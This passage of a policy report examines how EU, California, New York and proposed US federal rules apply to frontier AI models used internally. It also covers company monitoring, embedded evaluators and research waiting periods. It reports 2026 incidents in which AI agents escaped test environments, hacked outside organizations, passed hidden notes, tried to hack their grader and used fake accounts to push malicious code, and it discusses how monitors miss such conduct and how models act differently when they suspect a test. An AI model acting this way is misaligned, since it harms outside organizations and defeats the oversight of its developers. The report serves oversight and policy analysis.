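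That chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), treats evaluation as integral to "the entire model lifecycle." Signatories agree to keep developing or using a model only if they have found its systemic risks acceptable, and they must consider the ability to automate AI research as one source of risk. But each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. Kwon and Casper warn that a company could describe its internal environment as low-risk and apply weaker safeguards there.

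The Code also requires companies to give the regulator a detailed Model Report, which must describe how they use the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. This is some of the information outsiders most lack. According to Kwon and Casper, the report is due only when a company places a model on the market, so for an internal model, officials would mainly see the company's general safety framework and any reports of serious incidents.

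That is hard to reconcile with Recital 97. If giving a model to staff in Dublin already counts as placing it on the market, the company should have to submit the full report then. Pistillo quotes Commission guidelines that support this view, as they include a model "used for internal processes" among their examples of placing a model on the market. The Commission could remove the doubt by stating when the report for an internal model is due.

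### The Commission's first cases

On August 2, 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. Companies that ignore them risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, in force since August 10, sets out how companies must give the Commission access to a model and how the Commission can appoint independent experts.

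The first cases concern AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic that broke out of their test environments during the summer and hacked outside organizations. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the Commission's AI Office, but the office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report cited in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, told the Commission's scientific panel on October 9 that the first requests to providers of the most advanced models covered security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. The panel's special meeting that day also covered recursive self-improvement, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*.

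Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month or in January. The Commission has confirmed only that it sent the requests and is assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) discusses whether the Act covers models that escape from a test. Some lawyers think the research exemption excludes them. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

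The Commission's position would be stronger for a model that the company also placed on the market, because the duty to assess such a model extends back into its development. The Commission might also use the rule that real-world testing is not exempt. Hugging Face's servers were real, but neither company intended to test its agents on real victims, so a court could decide that the rule covers only deliberate tests. If the Commission loses on this point, the Act will offer little protection against accidents that happen before staff start using a model.

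### California and New York

The two state laws avoid some of this uncertainty by mentioning internal use directly. California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and New York enacted the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December. Kwon and Casper compared the two laws in January 2026 and found their rules for large frontier developers nearly identical, with a few important differences.

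| Duty or protection | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Must cover catastrophic risk from internal use | Same |
| Review of risk assessments | Before release or "extensive" internal use | Same |
| Confidential summary of risks from internal use | Every three months | Same |
| Report of a critical safety incident | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
| Report if death or serious injury is imminent | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
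| Registration | None | Required, with renewal every two years |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for some safety staff, and an anonymous reporting channel | No provisions |

The framework must specifically address the risk that a model could get around the company's oversight. The company must also review the framework every year and publish any material change within 30 days. These duties apply even if the company never sells the model, which makes both laws clearer on internal use than the EU's.

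However, neither law defines "extensively." The word could refer to how many people use a model, how much computing power it takes, how long they use it, or how much the company depends on the results. Six months of daily use by a whole research department would surely count. A month-long trial with ten engineers might not, even if one of them let the model change the training code. The definition may also affect the quarterly reports, which summarize the company's risk assessments, because a company that does not consider its use extensive may have fewer assessments to include.

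Both laws also define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. A company must therefore publish a transparency report when it releases a model, but not when it gives the model only to its staff. State officials may learn about the risks of internal use months before the public does.

Officials receive summaries but not the underlying test results, and neither law gives them an independent way to check what a company tells them. A regulator who sees only a summary could easily miss a difference like the one between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report.

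New York's registration rule partly solves the problem of finding the companies. A large developer must file a disclosure statement with an office in the Department of Financial Services before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. The register does not list the company's internal models or describe what they can do, and the RAISE Act covers only models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York.

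California's law is stronger on whistleblowers. Companies must give covered employees an anonymous way to report concerns and update them every month on the investigation. But the protections apply only to staff responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. An ordinary engineer who sees an agent switch off its own monitoring may not qualify, even though engineers are well placed to notice this because they use the agents all day. The best state law would combine New York's register and 72-hour deadline with California's reporting channel, and protect whistleblowers among everyone who works with the models.

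### Three proposals in Congress

By early December 2026, Congress had not passed any of its major proposals to regulate frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), from the news outlet Transformer, compares three of them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, so the duties in California and New York would remain. The last column of the table is an inference from these main provisions.

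| Proposal | Sponsor or status | What sets it apart | Likely effect on a model that only staff use |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan | No binding federal safety standards | Depends on whether the evaluations and the power to block models extend to internal use |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Approval before a company releases an advanced model | Staff could use the model while the company waits for approval |
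| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for unintended harm to third parties, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Evaluators could observe internal use, and victims of an escaped agent could have a claim |

Approval before release would protect customers, but it could also widen the gap in access between staff and everyone else. If approval took three months, employees would have the model for at least three months before the public did, and the company could use that time to build the next one. A rule for release therefore needs a rule for internal use as well.

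The SAFE AI Act comes closest to providing one. Evaluators inside a company would not have to wait for the company to decide that a change was worth reporting, and liability would give the company a financial reason to contain its agents even when nobody was watching. The main drawback is that most of the Act's measures would take 18 months to start, and Anthropic's rate of progress roughly doubled in less time than that.

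### One model used internally for six months

A hypothetical company has researchers in San Francisco, New York and Dublin, and has signed the EU's Code of Practice. On January 4, 2027, it gives them all a new model to use as a coding agent. On March 10, it discovers that the agent has broken into another company's servers. In April it lets the agent launch training runs without asking, and on July 5 it releases the model to customers.

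The table assumes that both state laws apply in the form Kwon and Casper described.

| Law | What the company owes | To whom | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Risk assessment and safeguards for the model | The AI Office can ask for evidence | By January 4, if use by Dublin staff brings the model under the Act |
| EU AI Act and Code | Model Report | AI Office | January 4 or July 5, depending on when the model counts as being on the market |
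| EU AI Act and Code | Report of the break-in, if it is a serious incident | AI Office | After March 10 |
| SB 53 | Safety framework that covers internal use | The public | Already online by January 4 |
| SB 53 | Summary of risks from internal use | California's Office of Emergency Services | Around April and July |
| SB 53 | Report of the break-in, if it is a critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | By March 25 |
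| SB 53 | Transparency report | The public | By July 5 |
| RAISE Act | Registration | Office in New York's Department of Financial Services | Before developing or operating the model in New York |
| RAISE Act | Report of the break-in, if it is a critical safety incident | The same office | By March 13 |
| RAISE Act | Framework, summaries and transparency report | The same office or the public | As in California |
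| Proposals in Congress | Nothing unless Congress passes them | Nobody | Not applicable |

Unless the EU requires the Model Report in January, the company could use its new model for nine weeks before it had to tell any official what the model was doing. The break-in would trigger reports in March only if it met the legal definitions. If it didn't, the first notice officials received would be the April summary, which might not describe the break-in.

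The new permission in April could matter more than the original rollout, because an agent that launches training runs can affect the next model. The company would not have to tell either state about it until the summary in July, when customers were about to get the model, and might leave it out even then if it judged the change immaterial. The EU's Code is better on this point because it lists access to additional tools as an example of a change that requires an updated Model Report, but this only applies if the model already has a report.

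If only the researchers in San Francisco used the model, much of the table would no longer apply. New York's law would probably not apply. The EU would have a weaker claim until July, although after the release the company would have to show that it had managed the risks during development. If the company never released the model, SB 53 would be the only one of these laws that clearly applied. A company could therefore have the fewest legal duties for a model that it considered too dangerous or too valuable to sell.

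### Industries that regulate products before sale

Laws in other fields apply to dangerous products long before anyone sells them. Stix and colleagues reviewed the rules for biological agents and toxins, new chemicals, new pesticides, nuclear reactor research, experimental aircraft, drugs and medical devices. They focused on biological agents, chemicals and pesticides, which they considered most like AI in how quickly, widely and irreversibly harm could spread. They found that rules in these fields often require developers to evaluate and reduce risks, share safety-critical information, and limit who inside the organization can handle the product.

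Nuclear regulation is the closest model for continuous oversight. Kwon and Casper note that US nuclear plants have government inspectors on site with real-time access to monitoring data. A similar arrangement should be affordable for frontier AI because there are so few companies. However, inspectors at AI companies would have more trouble knowing what to look for. Engineers know which temperatures and pressures are dangerous in a reactor, but nobody has an equally reliable measure of when an AI agent has become unsafe. Reactors also change slowly, while an AI agent can get new tools overnight.

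Drug companies must give the US Food and Drug Administration their trial plans before testing and report results along the way. This is a useful precedent for sharing confidential research with a regulator, but a weaker one for deciding when duties should begin. A drug trial deliberately exposes people to risk, whereas an AI company using its own model internally may not expect to affect anyone outside the company. The comparison is good only if an accident or theft is likely enough to justify similar caution.

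The EU's chemicals law gives scientific research lighter treatment only when it involves less than one tonne of a substance a year, which an inspector can check by weighing the substance. The closest equivalent for AI, which Kwon and Casper discuss, is a limit on how much computing a company may use to run an internal model before further duties apply. Such a limit would stop a company from avoiding the rules by calling everything research.

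A computing limit could still miss the most worrying uses. A model that answers a million harmless questions may use far more computing than an agent that makes one bad change to the training code. As an alternative, Kwon and Casper suggest basing duties on what a model does, such as handling sensitive infrastructure or running with reduced safeguards, but regulators would then depend on the company's description of how it uses the model. It would make sense to use both, so that duties begin when a model passes the computing limit or when the company lets it change the training or oversight of other models.

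### Cost, secrecy and slower research

Rules for internal use would cost companies money, and a badly written rule could burden thousands of harmless experiments. Kwon and Casper reply that companies already have to meet safety and security requirements when they release comparable models, so the same requirements could apply to internal models. If a model is later released to customers, much of the work of meeting those requirements would only have been done earlier.

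That answer is less convincing for models that never reach customers, or that change every day. Full tests after every change would be wasteful, so a regulator could require a new assessment only when a model gains a dangerous capability, takes on a new type of high-stakes work or causes repeated incidents. Companies might then train models to score just below the threshold, so the regulator would need to keep some tests secret and change them regularly.

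Confidentiality is a more serious concern, because a regulator's files could leak to a competitor or become public through transparency laws. Kwon and Casper accept that AI companies have legitimate trade secrets, but point out that regulators in banking, nuclear power and medicine already handle confidential information. An AI regulator would need secure facilities and staff who could understand the records. Until it had them, inspecting sensitive records at the company would be safer than collecting copies.

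Regulation could also make internal models more secure. A model that automates research is attractive to thieves, and protecting it may require isolated networks, special hardware and closer checks on employees. These measures cost money and slow the work down. Kwon and Casper argue that competition discourages companies from spending enough on security, since whoever reaches a powerful capability first may gain a lasting advantage. A common security standard would reduce that pressure, at least among the companies it covered.

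The remaining objection is that rules would slow research, including research on safety, and help competitors in countries without them. How much they would slow it depends on the rule. A company can register a model or send a quarterly summary while its staff keep working. Even a mandatory check like the one Anthropic ran on Mythos Preview, which took 24 hours, would use up only about half a percent of a six-month period. A requirement to get government approval before any internal use could take much longer, and would need correspondingly better evidence of danger. (Waiting periods impose a delay on purpose, so the case for them is different.)

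None of these rules will achieve much if companies can ignore them without penalty. Kwon and Casper list fines tied to revenue, a ban on new releases until the company complies, and personal liability for executives who knowingly misrepresent internal systems. A ban on releases would hurt a company that depends on customers, even if the violation involved a model that was never for sale. But a regulator can only punish violations it discovers, and an employee will often be the first to notice one involving an internal model.

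## How internal use is monitored, and by whom

Employees usually notice that an internal model has misbehaved because the company kept a record of what it did. *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, draws on 25 expert interviews to map how people oversee AI systems. The report, written for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, covers auditing a model before deployment, monitoring it while it works, and investigating incidents afterward. Oversight of internal use depends heavily on monitoring, because Anthropic saw Mythos Preview's most worrying behavior only once staff were using it, and investigators can only study what somebody recorded.

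### From record to response

An agent's transcript normally contains its instructions, its written reasoning, the commands it ran and the results. A company can also record activity on the computers the agent uses, which may reveal what the transcript leaves out. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company expanded these records during 2026 to detect unexpected behavior as it happened.

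If an agent's activity isn't recorded, no later monitoring step can make up for it. Mowshowitz's list of mistakes that Anthropic disclosed in its August risk report includes a case in which unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring. Anthropic says it is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections than it intended.

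The record also has to be accurate. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) argues that companies should treat the software that records and displays an agent's actions as critical to security, because an agent that can alter its own record can mislead everyone who relies on it. Rein, who works at METR, thinks current models are still fairly bad at hiding what they do. Recent incidents left plenty of evidence in the logs.

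Software does most of the monitoring. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) distinguishes asynchronous monitoring from blocking interventions. Asynchronous monitoring examines transcripts after the agent has acted, so it doesn't interrupt anyone's work but can only discover harm that has already happened. A blocking intervention examines an action before it takes effect, so it can prevent harm, but every false alarm holds up an employee.

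By the end of August, asynchronous monitoring covered most of Anthropic's internal use of frontier models as agents. The most autonomous agents also worked in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) or under a classifier that could block their actions. Software reviewed changes to infrastructure code before engineers merged them. After the summer's incidents, Anthropic used a stricter classifier for hacking tests of unreleased models. If a model tries to break out of its test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

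That person can still make the wrong decision. Anthropic's software flagged some of its reinforcement learning environments (the tasks a model practices on) as defective, for instance because a model could cheat. Human reviewers wrongly dismissed the warnings as false alarms, so the defective tasks stayed in training longer than they should have. The company is now tightening its criteria for dismissing a warning. People who review agents' work are probably also tempted to dismiss alerts, especially if most of the ones they see turn out to be harmless.

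Somebody must also have the authority to stop the model. Rein cites a case in which OpenAI's monitoring software took no more than 15 minutes to flag an agent that had contacted a chatbot outside the company. A person began reviewing the case three minutes later, and OpenAI ended the run two and a half hours after that. The reviewer may have needed the time to work out what was going on, but an agent can do a great deal in that time. It would be safer to pause the agent first and investigate afterward, since a false alarm would then delay only one agent's work by a few hours.

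Anthropic argues that serious sabotage would fail partly because, in Mowshowitz's summary, a model would have to think about its plan a lot to succeed even once, so monitors should catch it at some point. If monitors have an independent 20% chance of catching each harmful step, their chance of catching at least one step in a 20-step plan is 1 − 0.8^20, or about 99%. But if the same flaw that makes them miss one step also makes them miss the rest, the chance could stay close to 20% however long the plan is. Mowshowitz is also skeptical because staff already see and tolerate some misbehavior, so they might not recognize the warning sign when it came.

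### What the incidents of 2026 revealed

The Hugging Face break-in was the most serious test of this kind of monitoring. According to Gioino, OpenAI had intentionally left safeguards off for the agents' hacking test, and its own report showed that its monitoring did not flag what they were doing. The agents had been passing notes to one another for months and turned out to have broken into a second company as well. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, points out that the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that it had detected an autonomous attack, and OpenAI said days later that its models were responsible (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #78*). In late September OpenAI disclosed another escape and paused training for the second time in three months.

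OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to scan about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which Claude might have had internet access. On July 30, Anthropic reported that Claude models had broken into three outside organizations. An evaluation partner had accidentally left the test environment connected to the internet, and the models were running without their usual safeguards. Mowshowitz raises the strong objection that Anthropic had argued its monitoring would detect it if its models misbehaved badly, yet the company missed these cases until another company's accident prompted it to look.

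The first scan was also incomplete. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company had relied on AI agents to search for the relevant transcripts, and the agents missed a set. Staff came across the missing transcripts in August while gathering material for METR, and found a fourth break-in, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software checked them for signs of internet access and passed 9.2 million to Claude, which found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

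Reading those 9.2 million transcripts at one minute each would take one person about 77 years of full-time work. Companies therefore have little choice but to have models review them, even though a reviewer from the same family as the model it is checking may share its blind spots. The results so far are mixed. Claude found all four known break-ins in the wider search, but Alan Chan, one of the research fellows Gioino interviewed, called the AI tools that investigators used on the Hugging Face records "super, super unreliable."

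Outside testers can also lose control of a model, as AISI evidently did in an incident it reported on August 4. It had given Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately switched on and the safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unauthorized actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes one run in which the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

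The cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, were milder. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions on data and web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. It considered the real-world impact minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

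| Incident | How it came to light | How long that took |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected an attack | About a week before OpenAI knew |
| Claude breaks into three organizations | Anthropic searched old transcripts | Until after OpenAI's disclosure in July |
| Claude breaks into a fourth organization | Anthropic was assembling transcripts for METR | About seven months |
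| OpenAI's agent contacts an outside chatbot | OpenAI's monitoring software flagged it | 15 minutes at most |

Only the last case went roughly as a company would want, but the table is biased toward failures because a company has less reason to publish anything about an agent that a classifier stopped immediately. Most of the incidents also happened during tests. Anthropic admits that its security work had neglected evaluations, especially those run by outside partners, and that it generally checked only a sample of their transcripts afterward. Its monitoring of employees' coding agents began earlier and covered more, so the failures during tests don't show that this monitoring works equally badly.

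### Low risk, for a reason that may not last

METR had a chance to judge that monitoring in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on October 20. The reviewers assessed the company's claim, in its August report, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but they attributed this mostly to the limits of what the models could do, and less to the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

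The distinction matters because models keep improving. Strong safeguards will still work when models become more capable, but if internal use is safe only because the current models lack the ability to get past the safeguards, somebody has to keep checking what the models can do. Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast in October as a year earlier, so a judgment about July's models is a poor guide to the ones staff will have the following summer.

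Jurkovic and colleagues also read examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its report. These examples led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was fairly limited. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but didn't, and it removed nothing. METR made small changes to wording and method in response to Anthropic's comments but kept all its conclusions.

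In May METR had similarly accepted that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk from automated research. It found Anthropic's case inadequate but was persuaded by evidence that emerged after the model's release, including its own tests. Such evidence would not exist for a model that never leaves the company, unless evaluators could test it there. METR also stress-tested OpenAI's internal monitoring in a pilot exercise and found several new vulnerabilities, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026).

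### When a model suspects a test

Companies could rely less on monitoring if a test before internal use reliably showed how a model would behave afterward. However, a model may suspect that it is being tested, and Anthropic's August risk report lists among its limitations the possibility that such awareness is more common than the company believes. Even a model that is sure it is being tested may behave normally. But if a model behaves better when it suspects a test, passing the test mainly shows how it behaves when it has that suspicion.

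Evaluators could try to look only at cases where the model didn't say it suspected a test, but there might be few of them. Suppose a model voiced suspicion in 96% of 1,000 cases, leaving 40. If it misbehaved in 1% of such cases, evaluators would have a two-thirds chance of seeing no misbehavior in those 40. They would need a far larger test or more realistic cases. Even then, a model may suspect a test without writing it down.

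Anthropic and AISI both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive of the models they tested after the hacking exercise, and that newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum reports that the two organizations disagree about why. Training may have improved the newer models, or the models may have detected that they were being evaluated. The two explanations lead to very different decisions about how much to let a model do unsupervised.

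A model that suspects its environment isn't real can also behave worse, because it can do real damage without intending any. Before the break-ins that Anthropic reported in July, the company's partner had told Claude that its environment was a simulation. According to Anthropic's preliminary investigation, Claude later found evidence that it was on the real internet, but may have interpreted that evidence to fit its belief that it was in a simulation.

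A single round of tests, like the 24-hour check on Mythos Preview, is better at finding reasons to hold a model back than at establishing that it is safe. It is still worth running because it takes only a day and will reveal some problems. Monitoring real work usefully complements it because the tasks are genuine and there are many more of them, although a model could suspect a test there too.

### Evaluators who work inside the company

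An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with almost as much access as an employee. In September 2026, Amodei proposed that every frontier developer should have a team of them, and committed Anthropic to having one whatever other companies did. The evaluators would verify that the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and how the company trains them. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

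Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had begun working with independent evaluators. It has brought six METR employees into its offices and given them company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic added that it was working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and Accenture, a consulting firm, and was in early talks with several other organizations, including Hugging Face.

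Giving evaluators day-to-day access could solve some problems that a written report leaves open. Jurkovic and colleagues had to judge Anthropic's monitoring from the company's description of it. An evaluator in the building can ask an engineer why an alert went unanswered, or request records that nobody thought to include. Such requests can help. Anthropic discovered the January break-in only because it was collecting transcripts for somebody else.

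The evaluators' independence is more contentious. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR took no payment for its November assessment. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research center that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges thinks a financial auditor with comparable ties would have to withdraw.

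The objection about social ties is fair but hard to act on immediately, because few people know how to evaluate a frontier model and many of them know one another. METR has twice told Anthropic in public that the company's evidence was inadequate, which counts in METR's favor. A friendly evaluator can still be too generous without realizing it, so having several organizations check the same company would help. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has argued that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. An evaluator's social ties matter less if a second team can repeat its test and get the same result.

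Gyges also argues that METR has too few people and no authority that Anthropic can't take away. Six people could read only a tiny fraction of 481 million transcripts, but they can check whether the monitoring software works and examine a few serious cases closely. The lack of authority is a bigger weakness. An embedded evaluator who thinks a model is too dangerous to use can warn the company's managers and eventually the public, but can't switch the model off.

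The effectiveness of a public warning would depend on what the evaluators are allowed to publish. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that METR can publish its conclusions without a veto from Anthropic, which is an improvement on the terms of the October review. Anthropic can still require METR to remove certain sensitive findings, so outsiders may hear that the evaluators are worried without learning exactly why, as happened in November.

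Giving more people access also creates some risk. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models in March, and in May had tried and failed to reach its internal data through a connection METR had accidentally left exposed. METR believes the attackers saw nothing sensitive in either case, but it called both near misses and increased its spending on security. An evaluator that holds several developers' secrets would be an attractive target. Working on the developer's own equipment should reduce the risk, because fewer secrets have to leave the developer.

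### The White House Accord

Anthropic's arrangement has some backing from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and technology executives signed on September 29, 2026. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to work with "independent auditors" on whether their systems do what their designers intended, and to try to prevent their AI tools from hacking other systems. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes four layers of oversight in the agreement, including internal controls, outside audits and scrutiny by company boards.

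The Accord is voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, and the White House was weighing whether to make the commitments binding. An independent auditor also need not be embedded in the company. A company could plausibly satisfy this wording by hiring an accounting firm to visit once a year, which would be far too infrequent to catch an agent's misbehavior as it happens.

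### Comparing the three kinds of watcher

Government inspectors are the main alternative to evaluators the company invites. In the table, inspectors are assumed to work on site, as they do at American nuclear plants.

| | Company monitoring | Embedded evaluators | Government inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Instant if software blocks an action, otherwise minutes to months | Days for a specific question, weeks or months for a full assessment | Quick on site, but slower if they need a formal order |
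| Access | Everything the company records | Close to an employee's, on terms the company has agreed to | Whatever the law allows |
| Independence | None, since managers also want the work finished | Separate employer, but the company can end the arrangement | Independent of the company, though open to political pressure |
| Power to stop a model | Yes | No, they can only warn | Yes, if the law grants it |

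Only the company's own software can stop an agent within seconds, so outsiders are more useful for checking that the software works. An embedded evaluator could ask how long the company took to respond to each serious alert in the past month, and how often a reviewer dismissed an alert that turned out to be right. A company under pressure to finish a model might prefer not to collect those figures.

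Inspectors would have the strongest legal position but would probably start with the least expertise. To address this, a government could require companies to admit qualified private evaluators who report to a regulator. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation. Such a law would best answer Gyges's objection if the regulator, not the company, chose the evaluators and decided when they could leave.

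## Waiting periods and rules that tie internal use to release

An embedded evaluator can watch how employees use a new model, but employees still get it before anyone else and can immediately use it to develop the next one. Other proposals would delay that use, either by imposing a waiting period on researchers or by letting them use the model only once the public can.

Amodei's reason for slowing down, which he gave in September 2026, was that AI had been advancing so much faster since roughly the summer that efforts to prevent harm needed time to catch up. In November he proposed a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, in a passage quoted in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). He accepts routine uses of AI in research, but thinks models may soon be able to build their successors without any human intervention or understanding, and that no company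 should let them. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) quotes him describing a wait between model generations as "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop."

### Who could use a new model, and when

Anthropic's rule is the mildest. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Anthropic describes the wait as an experiment in the commitment, which Häggström (2026) quotes in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. The rule covers only capabilities research, so staff can still use the model for safety research or ordinary engineering. The wait could get longer, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

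Amodei also wants a law that would make every frontier developer wait, initially for 60 to 90 days. The law would cover models with "significantly greater capabilities," and a government agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

Patel likes this idea but would also bar companies from using a model to build its successor until the public had been able to use that model for at least 90 days. Companies could still take as long as they needed to build safeguards before release, and the public version could refuse to help with frontier AI research. In his example, Anthropic could not use Mythos for its own AI research unless Fable was also out.

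Brinton would let companies use only publicly released models for internal research but would not require them to wait after a release. A company could release a model in the morning and give it to its researchers that afternoon.

The strictest version came earlier, in August, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggested in *How to pace the US frontier* that companies should wait perhaps nine months after a model finishes training before using it for AI research.

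In this invented example, a company finishes training a model on January 1, 2027, and has its safeguards for customers ready on March 1. The table shows when the model could start helping to build its successor.

| Rule | If the company releases the model on March 1 | If the company never releases it |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | January 1, or after any internal tests | The same |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | January 15 | January 15 |
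| Brinton's rule | March 1 | Never |
| Amodei's legal wait, at 90 days | April 1 | April 1 |
| Patel's rule | May 30 | Never |
| Nine-month wait | October 1 | October 1 |

### What happens to the incentive to use a model first

A fixed wait before using a new model for capabilities research makes the model less valuable to its developer for a while, but gives the developer little reason to release it sooner. Researchers would keep using the previous model on the same chips, so the wait would free little computing power for customers. Staff would also still have the new model before customers do for all other work.

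Anthropic's voluntary wait also puts it at a disadvantage, because OpenAI can keep using its own newest models immediately. A law would remove this disadvantage, at least among American companies.

Release-first rules change the incentive much more. At present, work on filters and customer access takes people away from research, which is one reason Patel expects the gap between internal and public models to grow. Under his rule or Brinton's, researchers couldn't use a new model until that work was finished. A company that wanted to build its next model quickly would then have a reason to finish the safeguards on the current one quickly. It could no longer use its best model for research while keeping it secret.

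The pressure to release would depend on how much better the new model was. If it was only slightly more useful than the last public one, a company might leave it unreleased and keep using the old one.

A related proposal, in *Could internal model transparency tame the AI race*, would require a company that uses a model internally to also offer it to researchers at other AI companies. As an example of why companies resist this, the paper cites Anthropic's decision in August 2025 to cut off OpenAI's access to its models because OpenAI staff were using Claude Code ahead of the launch of GPT-5. If competitors always got the same tools, using a model internally would give its developer much less of an advantage. But sharing models might also speed up research across the whole industry, which is the opposite of what a waiting period is meant to do.

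### How much progress a wait costs

Suppose a company trains a new model every 90 days. The newest model makes its research twice as fast as it would be without AI, and the previous model makes it 1.8 times as fast. The doubling is close to METR's estimate of how much Anthropic's progress has accelerated, but the 1.8 is a guess.

During a wait, research runs at 1.8 instead of 2, so it is 10% slower than it could have been:

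days lost = length of the wait × (1 − 1.8 ÷ 2)

A 14-day wait therefore loses 1.4 days of progress, and a 90-day wait loses nine, measured at the speed the newest model would have allowed. The loss is small because researchers can still use a model that was the company's best a few months earlier.

Other assumptions give much higher figures.

| Assumption | Days lost per 90 days with a 14-day wait | Days lost per 90 days with a 90-day wait |
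|---|---|---|
| The original example | 1.4 | 9 |
| The newest model triples research speed, and the previous one still multiplies it by 1.8 | 5.6 | 36 |
| The newest model doubles research speed, and the previous one is no help | 7 | 45 |
| A new model arrives every 30 days, and each is 90% as useful as the next | 4.2 | About 24 |

In the last case, a 90-day wait would keep researchers three models behind. Losses of nine days a cycle would also add up to 36 days over four cycles, which take about a year. The loss from each wait would increase if the improvement from one model to the next kept growing.

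The actual loss from waiting could also be smaller than in the original example. A company needs some of the 14 days for safety tests anyway, and researchers take time to learn what a new model can do. Managers could schedule other work for those two weeks.

### The AI Futures Project's estimates

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, has a computer model of how AI could speed up its own progress. Lifland used it to estimate how much the waiting periods would delay two milestones: AI that can fully automate AI research, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

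| Rule | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout the acceleration | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60-to-90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3½ to 5 months |

These are medians, and Lifland stresses that both figures for the longer wait are highly uncertain. He also made the generous assumption that this wait would start in January 2027 and apply to every incremental improvement to a model. A real law would probably start later and miss some of the small improvements.

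Gould and Bostock used the same computer model to calculate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Any mistake in that model would affect both results, so their similarity is not independent confirmation. The total delay can exceed a single wait because the rule applies again to each new AI model.

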